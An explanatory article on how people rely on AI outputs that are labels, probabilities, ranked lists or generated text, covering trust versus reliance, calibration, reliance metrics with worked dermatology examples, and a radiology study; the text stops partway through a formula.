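# How people rely on AI outputs that are probabilities, ranked lists or free text, and how interfaces can help them trust to the right degree

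## What it means to rely on an output that is not a single label

Reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) is what a person does with a system's output, which may be to adopt it, adopt part of it, check it or set it aside. Researchers study reliance because even a system that is usually right does harm when people follow its mistakes and doesn't help when they ignore its correct answers. Psychologists and engineers developed the main ideas for autopilots, alarms and factory controllers, and researchers in human-computer interaction later applied them to software that classifies images, predicts risks and writes text. Most of this work assumed an output that a person can only accept or reject, but many systems now produce a probability, a list of candidates or several paragraphs of prose.

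### One skin lesion, four outputs

A doctor photographs a dark spot on a patient's skin and runs the picture through an AI system, which returns the word "benign". The doctor must then decide whether to accept that label. Many studies have used single-label outputs like this. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians for skin cancer diagnosis* collected 31 studies on dermoscopic images (magnified close-ups of the skin), and in 18 of them the AI chose only between "benign" and "malignant". *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) places this arrangement in the older tradition of supervisory control, in which the machine in effect makes the choice and the human approves or dismisses it.

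Suppose the system returns "20% chance of melanoma" instead of a single label. The doctor may believe this number completely and still not know whether to cut the spot out or send the patient home. The doctor also needs a level of risk at which to act, which depends on how bad a missed melanoma is compared with an unnecessary biopsy. Two doctors can therefore accept the same 20% and make opposite decisions without either of them misusing the system. One patient's diagnosis also can't prove the number wrong, because a 20% chance allows for either result.

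A third version of the software shows a ranked list of diagnoses, and the doctor decides how far down to look and which entry to pick. The reader study in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* used seven diagnostic categories, including the ordinary mole (melanocytic nevus) and melanoma. A list might rank the mole first and melanoma second. If the spot is in fact a melanoma, the top answer is wrong but the list still includes the correct diagnosis. A doctor who looks only at the first entry will miss it, while one who picks the second is still relying on the system despite rejecting its top answer.

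In the last version, the AI writes advice: "This looks like an ordinary mole. The border is regular and the colour is even. Melanoma is unlikely. Have it looked at again in twelve months, or sooner if it bleeds." That text contains several claims, meaning statements that can each be right or wrong independently. The doctor might agree about the mole, notice that the border is actually ragged, and bring the next appointment forward to three months. It is unclear whether this counts as reliance. In *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, Liao describes a range from complete adoption to complete rejection. In between, people may adopt some of a text and edit it, take up a single sub-point, or borrow only its themes. Correctness is also less clear-cut. The doctor can check the remark about the border against the photograph, but "twelve months" is partly a judgement about how much risk and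 how many appointments are reasonable. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) identify this complication in generated text generally, which can be partly correct or a matter of opinion.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

The terms for inappropriate reliance are older than these AI systems. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the *use* of automation, meaning switching it on or off, from *misuse* (relying on it too much) and *disuse* (neglecting it). They added *abuse* for designers and managers who automate a job without regard for how well people can then perform it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that most later work builds on, gives examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted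 off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an accident that involved choosing from a list. In December 1995, an American Airlines crew descending towards Cali, Colombia, typed part of the code for a navigational beacon near the city. The flight computer listed the matching beacons, and the crew took the first, which was at Bogotá, several dozen miles behind them. The aircraft turned towards it and soon afterwards struck a mountain. The crew had to choose among alternatives and had every reason to want the computer's help, so "accept or reject" describes their decision badly.

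Lee and See treat reliance as engaging or disengaging a machine. They acknowledge that it is "often a more graded process", but say the two-way version makes misuse and disuse easier to discuss. Research on AI advice mostly kept this simplification but applied it to each output instead of the whole machine. *Over-reliance* now usually means adopting an incorrect output, and *under-reliance* means rejecting a correct one.

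Defining over-reliance case by case changed its meaning. Dzindolet and colleagues define misuse and disuse by gains and losses, so a person misuses an aid by relying on it when ignoring it would give better results. If a system is right in 95 cases out of 100 and a user has no way to spot the other five, following it every time is sensible and does not count as misuse. The case-by-case definition counts each wrong output the user follows, so the same user over-relies five times. Over-reliance on a single output therefore does not by itself show that the user judged badly.

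*Appropriate reliance* means adopting outputs when they are right and not when they are wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) points out that this is possible only if the errors have a pattern that a person can detect. If errors are random, the best a user can do is always follow the system if it is better on average than they are, or never follow it if it is worse. Benk and Sokol raise a deeper objection, that this definition assumes somebody knows the correct answer and that the goals and options stay fixed while the person decides. The objection has little force for a label such as "benign", because a laboratory can establish whether the lesion was a melanoma. It is much stronger for a paragraph of advice about whether to wait twelve months, because a laboratory cannot establish whether a particular patient should have waited, given what they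 fear and what a scar would mean to them.

### Trust is not reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. In their account, which borrows from social psychology, beliefs about a machine shape trust in it, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Researchers can observe reliance directly, but they have to measure trust with a questionnaire or infer it.

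Mehrotra and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, note that researchers often use "appropriate trust", "calibrated trust" and "appropriate reliance" interchangeably. Some experiments ask people only whether they would rely on a system, without measuring whether they do. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) correctly calls this *intended reliance*, which comes one step before behaviour in Lee and See's chain.

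Lee and See write that trust "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance". Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer, who may distrust an adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option, or may generally trust the adviser but decide that a particular recommendation is wrong. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complain about AI's invented facts and shallow reasoning but still use it.

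A little arithmetic shows why this need not be foolish. Liao sets out a model in which a user compares two expected payoffs. Let *Pm* be the user's estimate of the chance that the model is right, *Ph* the estimate of the chance that they are right on their own, *R* the reward for a correct decision and *L* the loss from a wrong one. Then:

- relying is worth *Pm*·*R* − (1 − *Pm*)·*L*
- not relying is worth *Ph*·*R* − (1 − *Ph*)·*L*

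Subtracting the upper line from the lower gives (*Ph* − *Pm*)·(*R* + *L*). Considering only this difference, the user should go with whichever source seems more likely to be right, however high the stakes. But working a case out takes effort. If *c* is that effort measured in the same units as *R* and *L*, thinking for oneself is worthwhile only if (*Ph* − *Pm*)·(*R* + *L*) is larger than *c*.

Suppose a user thinks they have an 80% chance of being right and the model has a 70% chance, and the effort of working independently offsets 2 units of gain. If *R* + *L* is 10, working independently has an expected gain of only 1, so the user follows the model despite trusting it less than themselves. If *R* + *L* is 100, the expected gain is 10, so working independently is worthwhile. The user's trust in the model is 70% in both cases, but they rely on it only in the first. *From Trust to Appropriate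 Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) gives an everyday example of this contrast, in which people have more reason to check an AI's draft when they might otherwise send their boss an unprofessional email than when the task is judging the mood of a tweet.

Time pressure acts on the same term, and it can increase or decrease reliance. A hurried doctor may accept "benign" without checking the photograph. Lee and See describe the reverse, an operator who trusts the automation and means to use it but lacks the time to engage it. The effect depends on whether using the system is quicker than doing without it. A one-word label is nearly always quicker, but a page of advice that the doctor must read and verify may not be. Some lapses don't fit this kind of calculation. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* lists operators who knowingly pick the worse option,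 as well as those who fail to notice that there is an alternative or misjudge its value.

### Calibration and discrimination

For people's trust to match a system's quality, the system has to give them evidence of that quality. This is usually a *confidence score*, a number for how likely the output is to be right. A score can be good in two different ways.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a system is well calibrated, about 70% of the cases to which it gives a 70% probability turn out true. *Discrimination* is how well a system's confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones, whatever its overall level of confidence. Three invented systems each name a diagnosis for the same 100 lesions, and each is right on 70.

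| System | Confidence scores | Right answers | Calibrated? | Do the scores separate right from wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 | 70 of 100 | Yes | No |
| B | 90% on 60, 40% on 40 | 54 of 60, 16 of 40 | Yes | Partly |
| C | 99% on 70, 90% on 30 | 70 of 70, 0 of 30 | No | Completely |

System A's score matches its overall accuracy but doesn't show the doctor which 30 of its answers are wrong. Unless the doctor can spot the errors by other means, they can only follow all of the answers or none, as Schemmer and colleagues describe for random errors. With system B, a doctor who re-examines just the 40 low-scoring lesions will look again at 24 of the 30 mistakes. System C gives a score of 90% to 30 answers, all of them wrong, so a doctor who takes the scores at face value will accept all 30. A doctor who had learned to read 90% as a warning would catch every error.

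The same problem can arise with the "20% chance of melanoma". If 20 in every 100 lesions at a clinic are melanomas, a program would be calibrated even if it gave 20% for every lesion without using the photograph.

Lee and See make a parallel distinction about people's trust. They call trust calibrated when its level matches what the automation can do, and use *resolution* for how finely trust separates different levels of capability. They add *specificity*, which is high when trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than the whole machine. A doctor who trusts system B "about 70%" on every lesion is well calibrated in their sense but has poor resolution. *Calibrated trust* in the stricter sense that matters for single decisions rises and falls with how likely the AI is to be right in the case at hand, so it requires calibration, resolution and specificity. A calibrated model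 does not guarantee this kind of trust, because the doctor still has to notice the score, understand it and let it change what they do.

### The two-stage experiment

Suppose a doctor and an AI both call a lesion benign. The doctor may have relied on the AI or reached the answer alone, and the final decision is the same either way. To tell the two apart, most experiments in this field have participants answer twice.

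The design comes from research on human advice, where it is called the judge-advisor system: a "judge" makes a decision, hears from an "advisor" and decides again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a typical version. Participants read a profile of a person, make a yes-or-no prediction and rate their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then see the AI's prediction with an explanation in words, and pick out the features that the AI highlighted to show that they have read the explanation. Finally, they predict and rate their confidence again. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy in Dermoscopic Melanoma Image Classification*, Maron and colleagues used the same design for skin lesions. Each of twelve dermatologists classified 100 images of melanomas and moles from experience alone, then saw the same images with a neural network's output and could revise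 their answers.

The informative trials are those where the participant's first answer differs from the AI's. A participant who then switches to the AI's answer has relied on the AI, and one who keeps their first answer has relied on themselves. Schemmer and colleagues exclude trials where the two answers already agree, because it is unclear whose judgement produced the result. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) also use the first answer to work out how well an ideal decision-maker could have done by combining what the person knew with what the AI offered. Raees and Papangelis found a sequential design of this kind in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. However, they had selected studies that measure appropriate reliance, and several of those measures require a first answer, so the share in the wider literature may well be lower.

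Two-stage experiments, in which people record their own answer before seeing the machine's, may understate how much people rely on a system that shows its answer from the start. Few people outside a laboratory write down their own diagnosis before looking at the machine's, and doing so may change how they use it. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that when people see an aid's answer first, they can use it as a shortcut instead of searching for evidence themselves (automation bias), and that committing to their own answer beforehand prevents this.

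Comparing a person's answers before and after they see the AI's output also works better for some outputs than others. A doctor can give a probability of melanoma before and after seeing the system's estimate of 20%, or name a diagnosis before and after reading a ranked list, and the difference is easy to record. When the AI gives a paragraph of advice, both of the doctor's answers may be paragraphs too, and somebody has to decide which changes between them came from the AI.

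## How reliance is measured for each kind of output

Labels are the easiest outputs to study, because a researcher can directly compare the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer. This comparison only partly works for numbers, ranked lists and generated text, so they need different measures.

### Labels

The simplest measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of all final answers that match the AI's. Suppose a doctor judges 200 lesions as benign or malignant, sees the AI's label for each, and then answers again. The doctor's first answers match the AI's labels for 100 lesions, and the doctor keeps those answers. For the other 100, the doctor switches to the AI's label 65 times. The agreement rate is 165 out of 200, or 82.5%, although the doctor changed only 65 answers after seeing the AI's labels.

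In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in over 15,000 real diagnostic decisions by 330 clinicians. The decisions came from four studies, which included MRI scans, heart traces and X-rays. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's effect on the clinicians varied considerably. They measured this effect by subtracting the first answers' agreement with the AI from the final answers' agreement with it. The largest difference was 0.27, for X-rays. In the MRI study, the odds that a clinician kept a wrong answer despite correct advice were about seven times the odds that they corrected it.

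The *switch rate* is the share of disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer, so for Adams it is 65%. Whether that is good depends on which answers Adams changed. Say the AI is right in 60 of the 100 disagreements and Adams is right in 40. Adams switches in 45 of the 60 and in 20 of the 40. Schemmer and colleagues score the two groups separately:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of right advice that a person adopts after a wrong first answer. For Adams it is 45/60, or 0.75.
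- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first answers that a person keeps against wrong advice. For Adams it is 20/40, or 0.5.

Two other doctors, Brown and Clark, could have the same switch rate as Adams and do much better or worse.

| Doctor | Switches when the AI is right (of 60) | Switches when the AI is wrong (of 40) | Switch rate | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right final answers (of 100) |
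|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 45 | 20 | 65% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 65 |
| Brown | 60 | 5 | 65% | 1 | 0.875 | 95 |
| Clark | 39 | 26 | 65% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 53 |

Clark switches just as often when the AI is wrong as when it is right, and would have done better by accepting every label, which gives 60 right answers. Adams does slightly better than 60, gaining 20 answers by rejecting wrong labels and losing 15 by rejecting right ones. Schemmer and colleagues turn this comparison into a general condition. A person beats the AI alone if the number of answers they gain by rejecting wrong advice is larger than the number they lose by rejecting right advice. The first number is relative self-reliance multiplied by the number of cases where only the person was right at first. The second is the share of right advice rejected multiplied by the number of cases where only the AI was right. The condition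 assumes that people don't change answers on which they and the AI agreed.

Neither score means much by itself, because someone who never switches has a perfect relative self-reliance of 1. Schemmer and colleagues measured both scores in an experiment where 199 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a label from a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. The classifier was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose 16 reviews on which it was right half the time. One group saw only the label, and the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the classifier most. Relative AI reliance was 30% without highlighting and 39% with it, while relative self-reliance hardly differed (72% and 69%).

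People without highlighting switched to wrong advice 28% of the time and to right advice 30% of the time, so they mostly stuck with their first answer whatever the AI's label was. This suggests that they could not recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% of right answers they kept as a sign that they could. With highlighting, people switched to wrong advice 31% of the time and to right advice 39% of the time, which is a small improvement in telling the two apart. The final accuracy of participants who saw the AI's labels did not differ significantly from their accuracy alone.

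The same experiment included a trust questionnaire. Participants who trusted the AI more had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, meaning they switched to the AI's answer more often both when switching helped and when it did harm. A trust score would therefore be a poor substitute for measuring either kind of switching.

Published figures for over-reliance are hard to compare, because researchers divide by different totals. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies judged only whether the final answer followed right or wrong advice, 10 used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a scheme that also labels the cases in which the person and the AI agreed at first. Suppose that Adams and the AI were both wrong on 15 of the 100 lesions they agreed about. Adams's over-reliance then has at least three values:

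- Among all 55 wrong labels, Adams ended up with the AI's answer on 35, which is 64%.
- Among the 40 wrong labels where Adams had been right at first, Adams switched on 20, which is 50%.
- Raees and Papangelis divide those same 20 switches by all 100 disagreements, which gives 20%.

The first figure includes 15 mistakes that Adams would have made without any AI. The second leaves them out but is calculated from fewer cases. Campagner and colleagues note that rates calculated on part of the data tend to be less certain, and in a short experiment very little data may remain. If there are 16 reviews, the classifier is right on eight of them and people are right a little over half the time, each participant's relative AI reliance depends on roughly four answers.

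### Numbers

A person who sees a number can move part of the way towards it, which a count of switches can't record. Researchers instead use *weight of advice*, the distance a person moved divided by the distance they could have moved to reach the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a doctor first puts the chance of melanoma at 40%, sees 60% from the system and settles on 50%, they have moved 10 of the 20 points between their first estimate and the system's. This fraction, 0.5, is called the weight of advice. The weight is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. It is negative if they move away from the advice and above 1 if they go past it.

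Some papers print the formula differently. Campagner and colleagues use absolute values, so a doctor who dropped from 40% to 30% after seeing the 60% would also score 0.5. The appendix by Raees and Papangelis has the fraction upside down, which would give 2 for the doctor who moved halfway.

The measure can also give extreme values when the first answer is close to the advice. If the doctor says 40%, the system says 42% and the doctor ends on 45%, the weight is 2.5 for a change of only five percentage points. If the first answer equals the advice, the weight is undefined. Averages can mislead too. If ten doctors ignore the advice and ten adopt it completely, the average weight is 0.5, even though no doctor moved halfway towards the advice.

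The ideal weight for the advice depends on whether the doctor or the system is better informed. In the simplest case, neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. The ideal weight is then the square of the doctor's typical error divided by the sum of the squares of both typical errors. If the doctor is typically off by 20 points and the system by 10, the ideal weight is 400/500, or 0.8, so a doctor who gives the advice a weight of 0.5 is using it too little. If the doctor is off by 10 and the system by 20, the ideal weight is 0.2, and 0.5 is too much.

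### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Labels need a standard of this kind too. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance depend on how each case turned out, and in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo and colleagues object to judging people by outcomes. Following advice that is 90% likely to be right is sound even when the advice proves wrong, provided the person's own answer was less likely to be right. Guo and colleagues credit Fok and Weld with distinguishing "outcome-graded" reliance from "strategy-graded" reliance, which is judged by how well each source could be expected to perform.

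One criticism of the usual method is that it leads to contradictory conclusions. In many experiments, people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow its advice too rarely. Yet when researchers break down the errors in such experiments, they find that most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong advice, and they call this over-reliance.

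Guo and colleagues compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. This decision-maker sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, knows how often each source is right in similar cases, and picks the answer more likely to be right. Suppose that 50 of the photographs in Adams's 100 disagreements with the AI are sharp and 50 are blurred. The AI is right on 45 of the sharp ones but only 15 of the blurred ones, and Adams is right on the other 35 blurred ones.

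| Way of deciding | Right answers (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Always follow the AI, the better single source | 60 |
| Ideal decision-maker: follow the AI on sharp photographs and Adams on blurred ones | 80 |
| Ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI 65 times | 74 |
| Adams | 65 |

The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 50 disagreements and Adams follows it in 65, so Adams relies on it too much overall. The third row shows the cost of that alone. Someone who had to follow the AI 65 times would do best to follow it on all the sharp photographs and on 15 of the blurred ones, and could expect 74 right answers. Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of the gain available from combining the two sources, which here is 80 − 60, or 20:

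- *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. It is (80 − 74)/20, or 0.3.
- *Discrimination loss* comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. It is (74 − 65)/20, or 0.45.

Adams achieves the remaining quarter of the possible gain. Telling Adams to follow the AI less often might recover the reliance loss, but recovering the discrimination loss would require helping Adams see which photographs the AI handles badly.

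The example also shows why 1 is the wrong target for the outcome-based scores. Even the ideal decision-maker accepts five wrong labels on sharp photographs and rejects 15 right ones on blurred photographs, which gives a relative AI reliance of 0.75 and a relative self-reliance of 0.875. Adams matches the ideal relative AI reliance of 0.75, which would be mistaken for under-reliance if the target were 1. Adams falls short of the ideal only in relative self-reliance.

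Guo and colleagues used their method to reanalyse three experiments published between 2019 and 2021, all with older AI systems. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from also having the human answers, so people had almost no chance of beating the AI, however well they used it.

Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from a law school admission test, along with help from an AI that was about as accurate as the people were. The researchers suspected that the AI's explanations had not helped because they made people rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but found that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general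 warning that it makes mistakes would have done little to help.

The remaining experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, tested the two-stage design itself by comparing people who answered alone before seeing the AI's output with people who saw it from the start. Participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, giving both a probability and a yes-or-no answer. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In their reanalysis, Guo and colleagues found that answering first brought people closer to the right overall level of reliance but made them slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI. The probabilities also had no fixed relation to the yes-or-no answers, so we can't assume that findings about one apply to the other.

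Campagner and colleagues object that this definition of appropriate reliance covers following right advice but not rejecting wrong advice. The objection is fair if one looks only at how often a person follows the AI, but the discrimination loss also counts cases where a person accepts wrong advice and could have avoided doing so. A more serious problem is that the ideal decision-maker knows things the participants may have had no way to learn. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, nobody told participants how accurate the classifier was, and they received no feedback after two practice reviews. A large discrimination loss in such a study shows how much room there is for improvement, but the study's design may have caused some of the loss.

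The method is harder to apply when every case is a different piece of text, because researchers can't observe how often the human and the AI are each right in similar cases. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate upper and lower bounds for the ideal score. Their method also assumes that the decision-maker chooses either the human's answer or the AI's. It doesn't cover a doctor who moves from 40% to 50% after seeing the AI's estimate of 60%, and they leave such answers to future work.

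### Ranked lists

None of the metrics that Raees and Papangelis catalogue accounts for rank. Agreement with the top entry is a poor measure of reliance on a list because it misses doctors who adopt a lower entry. In a two-stage experiment, where doctors give a diagnosis before and after seeing the list, researchers can record which entry each doctor picks, whether the doctor had already named it, and whether the right diagnosis was on the list. Relative AI reliance is then the share of wrong first diagnoses that doctors correct when the right one is on the list, calculated separately for each rank at which it appears.

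Those figures can't show why people chose an entry. If most doctors pick the first diagnosis, they may be drawn to whatever is at the top, or they may have examined all the entries and agreed with the system. A sensible ranking puts the most likely answer first, so favouring the first entry can be good judgement.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by showing different doctors the same photograph and the same five diagnoses, with the diagnoses in a random order for each doctor. If 50% choose melanoma when it is listed first and 30% when it is third, the 20-point difference is due to its position, because everything else is the same. Whether this effect does harm depends on whether melanoma is the correct diagnosis, so researchers need to make the comparison separately for correct and incorrect diagnoses.

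Shuffling a ranked list removes the information that its order carries. Participants who know that the order is random have no reason to follow it and may read further down than they otherwise would. Those who wrongly believe the list is still ranked may be reasonable to prefer the top entry, given what they were told. Swapping only two neighbouring entries at a time keeps most of the ranking intact, but it can't show what happens when the right answer is far down the list.

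### Generated text

Most of the measures above come from tasks with a known right answer, where the person accepts or rejects the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis found this in a search for studies up to December 2025, and they describe measures for generative AI as "highly underexplored". Because of how they selected studies, they would have missed work on writing or conversation that used other measures. But Ibrahim and colleagues found the same pattern in research on language models (systems that generate text). The few studies that measured reliance on these models mostly had people judge whether factual statements were true or false, which reduces the model's text to a true-or-false label.

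Ibrahim and colleagues propose, but did not test, several measures better suited to text. One is to count the parts of an output that a person accepts. For example, the advice about the mole in the previous section made about six claims. A doctor who corrects the remark about the border and shortens the twelve-month interval, but keeps the rest, has adopted four of them. If a specialist marks each claim as right or wrong, a researcher can also calculate the share of right claims adopted and the share of wrong ones rejected.

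Counting the claims that a doctor adopts from the AI's text is the closest equivalent to the measures for labels. Like them, it needs a first answer, in this case a note that the doctor writes before seeing the AI's text. A simple count gives "the colour is even" the same importance as "melanoma is unlikely", and it misses anything the AI left out. Claims can also depend on each other. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether a person has relied on a language model if they accept its argument but reject its recommendation. A count would only show that they accepted one and rejected the other.

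Another approach compares the AI's text with the person's finished work. *Edit distance* is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, usually divided by the length. It is easy to compute but can badly misrepresent how much the meaning changed. If a doctor changes "Melanoma is unlikely" to "Melanoma is likely", they delete only two of 20 characters, so the texts are 90% the same by this measure even though the doctor has reversed the AI's conclusion. A doctor who accepts everything the AI wrote but rewrites it in their own words would appear to have relied on very little of it.

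*Semantic similarity*, in which software compares the meaning of sentences or paragraphs, handles rewording better. But it doesn't show whether a doctor took the meaning from the AI, since two competent doctors who describe the same mole will write similar notes independently. Researchers would need to measure how similar the notes are when doctors work without the AI, and count only the similarity above that level as reliance.

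In a longer conversation there may be no single output to compare with. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest scoring each turn for how much it influences what the person does next, and checking whether early suggestions restrict later decisions. Comparing only the first and last drafts would miss a suggestion that the doctor took up in the second message and based everything else on. But the doctor's questions also shape the replies, so an idea that seems to come from the AI may be the doctor's own, reworded. Some influence also doesn't appear in the text, such as when the AI's first reply makes the doctor think only about skin cancer and never ask about an infection.

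Researchers can also record whether people check what they read, for example by logging follow-up questions and clicks on sources. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that heavy reliance with little checking may be a warning sign even when the usual scores look good, because a person who never checks and happens to receive correct answers has only been lucky. But logs miss some checks, such as when a specialist compares a claim with what they remember, and a click doesn't prove that anyone read the page. Not checking can also be reasonable, because checking is sometimes more trouble than the error it would prevent.

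To measure whether people adopt and check the right parts of a text, researchers have to know which parts are wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest planting errors in an AI's output and plotting how often people rely on it against how often it is correct. This works for facts such as the shape of a border, but not for advice such as "twelve months", which is partly a matter of judgement.

For questions like that, Ibrahim and colleagues would look at what happened to the person afterwards, even if that means waiting days or weeks. They suggest calling reliance appropriate when someone relied on the AI and achieved what they wanted, and over-reliance when they relied on it and did not. Under-reliance would mean failing without the AI when relying on it would have succeeded, which is hard to measure because it requires knowing what would have happened if the person had relied on it. The proposal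 avoids the need for a correct answer, but Guo and colleagues' objection to judging by outcomes applies to it. If a patient follows good advice to wait twelve months and the mole turns out, as rarely happens, to be a melanoma, this definition would count the patient as having over-relied.

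## Combining a probability with one's own judgement

A doctor who reads "20% chance of melanoma" has to decide how much risk justifies a biopsy and whether anything they know about the patient should change the 20%. Probability theory gives a rule for each decision, so researchers can compare people's behavior with those rules.

### How high the risk has to be

Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm (here an unnecessary biopsy) and *M* the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the chance of melanoma is *p*:

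- taking the biopsy has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)·*F*
- leaving the spot alone has an expected cost of *p*·*M*

The biopsy is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which happens when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for a biopsy is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. At a risk of 20%, the expected harm, counting a false alarm as 1, is 0.8 for a biopsy and 1.8 for waiting, so the doctor should take the biopsy even though the spot is probably benign. If a miss did only twice as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold would be 33% and the doctor should wait.

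A system that gives only a label has a decision threshold built in, which the user doesn't see. If it names whichever diagnosis is more likely, the threshold is 50%, which suits only users for whom a false alarm and a missed case are equally bad. A doctor who sees "benign" can't tell whether the risk of malignancy is 1% or 49%. If the system gives a probability instead, the doctor has to choose the threshold, and may never have thought about what it should be.

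In practice, thresholds vary a lot. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) estimated them for radiologists who gave both a probability for each finding on a chest X-ray and a recommendation on whether to follow it up. By the median estimate, a false alarm was about half as bad as a miss, which implies a threshold of 33%. The middle half of the thresholds ranged from 21% to 56%. Some of this variation may not be real, because a radiologist who habitually overstates risks will seem to have a high threshold. Radiologists also don't usually make the treatment decision, as stated in the study's instructions.

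### Adding what the user knows

Suppose the AI puts the risk at 30% from a photograph, and the patient then mentions that the spot has changed over the past few months. Suppose also that patients with melanoma report such a change three times as often as patients with harmless moles. This figure of 3 is the *likelihood ratio* of the evidence. The doctor can combine it with the AI's estimate by using odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

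1. A risk of 30% is odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43.
2. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives 0.43 × 3 = 1.29.
3. Odds of 1.29 are a risk of 1.29/2.29, or about 56%.

This works only if the evidence is new. Suppose the doctor instead notices a ragged border, which is also three times as common in melanomas. The AI's estimate is based on the same photograph, and if it already takes the border into account, the risk is still 30%. A doctor who multiplies the odds by 3 has counted the border twice. This mistake can change the decision. If the AI's estimate were 5%, double counting would raise it to 14%, and a doctor with a threshold of 10% would take a biopsy even though the risk was still 5%.

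A person's own evidence often overlaps only partly with what the AI has used. In that case, the odds should be multiplied by the likelihood ratio among lesions that get the same estimate from the AI. If the AI says 30%, and ragged borders are 1.5 times as common in melanomas as in moles with that estimate, multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives a combined risk of 39%. Hardly any doctor could know that ratio, so even someone who understands the rule will find it hard to apply.

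### The radiology experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested how well radiologists combine an AI's probabilities with their own judgement, in a study first circulated in June 2023 and revised several times since. They recruited 227 radiologists to read the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The AI, a 2019 image classifier called CheXpert, gives a probability for each of a set of findings. Radiologists worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities as well, with the patient's clinical history as well, or with all three. They knew that the AI used only the X-ray. For each finding, they set their own probability on a slider.

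The researchers used three designs because each has a weakness:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 under each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. This avoids memory effects but can't show how a radiologist's view of one patient changes.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it, so the effect of the AI is mixed with the effect of a second look.

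Five experienced chest radiologists gave probabilities for every patient to decide which answers were right, and a finding counted as present if their average was above 50%. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

Judged against this panel, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Without the AI, the radiologists' probabilities were on average 21 percentage points away from the AI's. Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced that gap by 4 points, but didn't bring the radiologists closer to the panel's verdict. With only the X-ray, their probabilities were on average 22.6 points away from the verdict (counting "present" as 100% and "absent" as 0%). The AI increased this distance by 0.3 points, which is not statistically significant, while clinical history reduced it by 0.9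 points, which is significant. The researchers offered some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy, but it made no detectable difference.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found a similar result with a simpler measure. It reanalysed the same radiologists' answers on 15 findings and counted an answer as right if it fell on the same side of 50% as the panel's. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. Most of these findings are rare, so someone who called all of them absent would also score highly.

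The average effect is small because larger positive and negative effects cancel out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a finding a very low probability, and worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. Someone who correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgement would not do worse on average in any range, because they could disregard an uninformative prediction. Agarwal and colleagues also report that the AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and worsened the performance of those who had been confident that a finding was absent. This is weaker evidence, because a person whose first reading was extreme by chance will tend to give a less extreme second reading with or without an AI.

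To explain these results, the researchers fitted a version of the odds rule that allows for mistakes:

final odds = (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)^*b* × (own odds)^*d*

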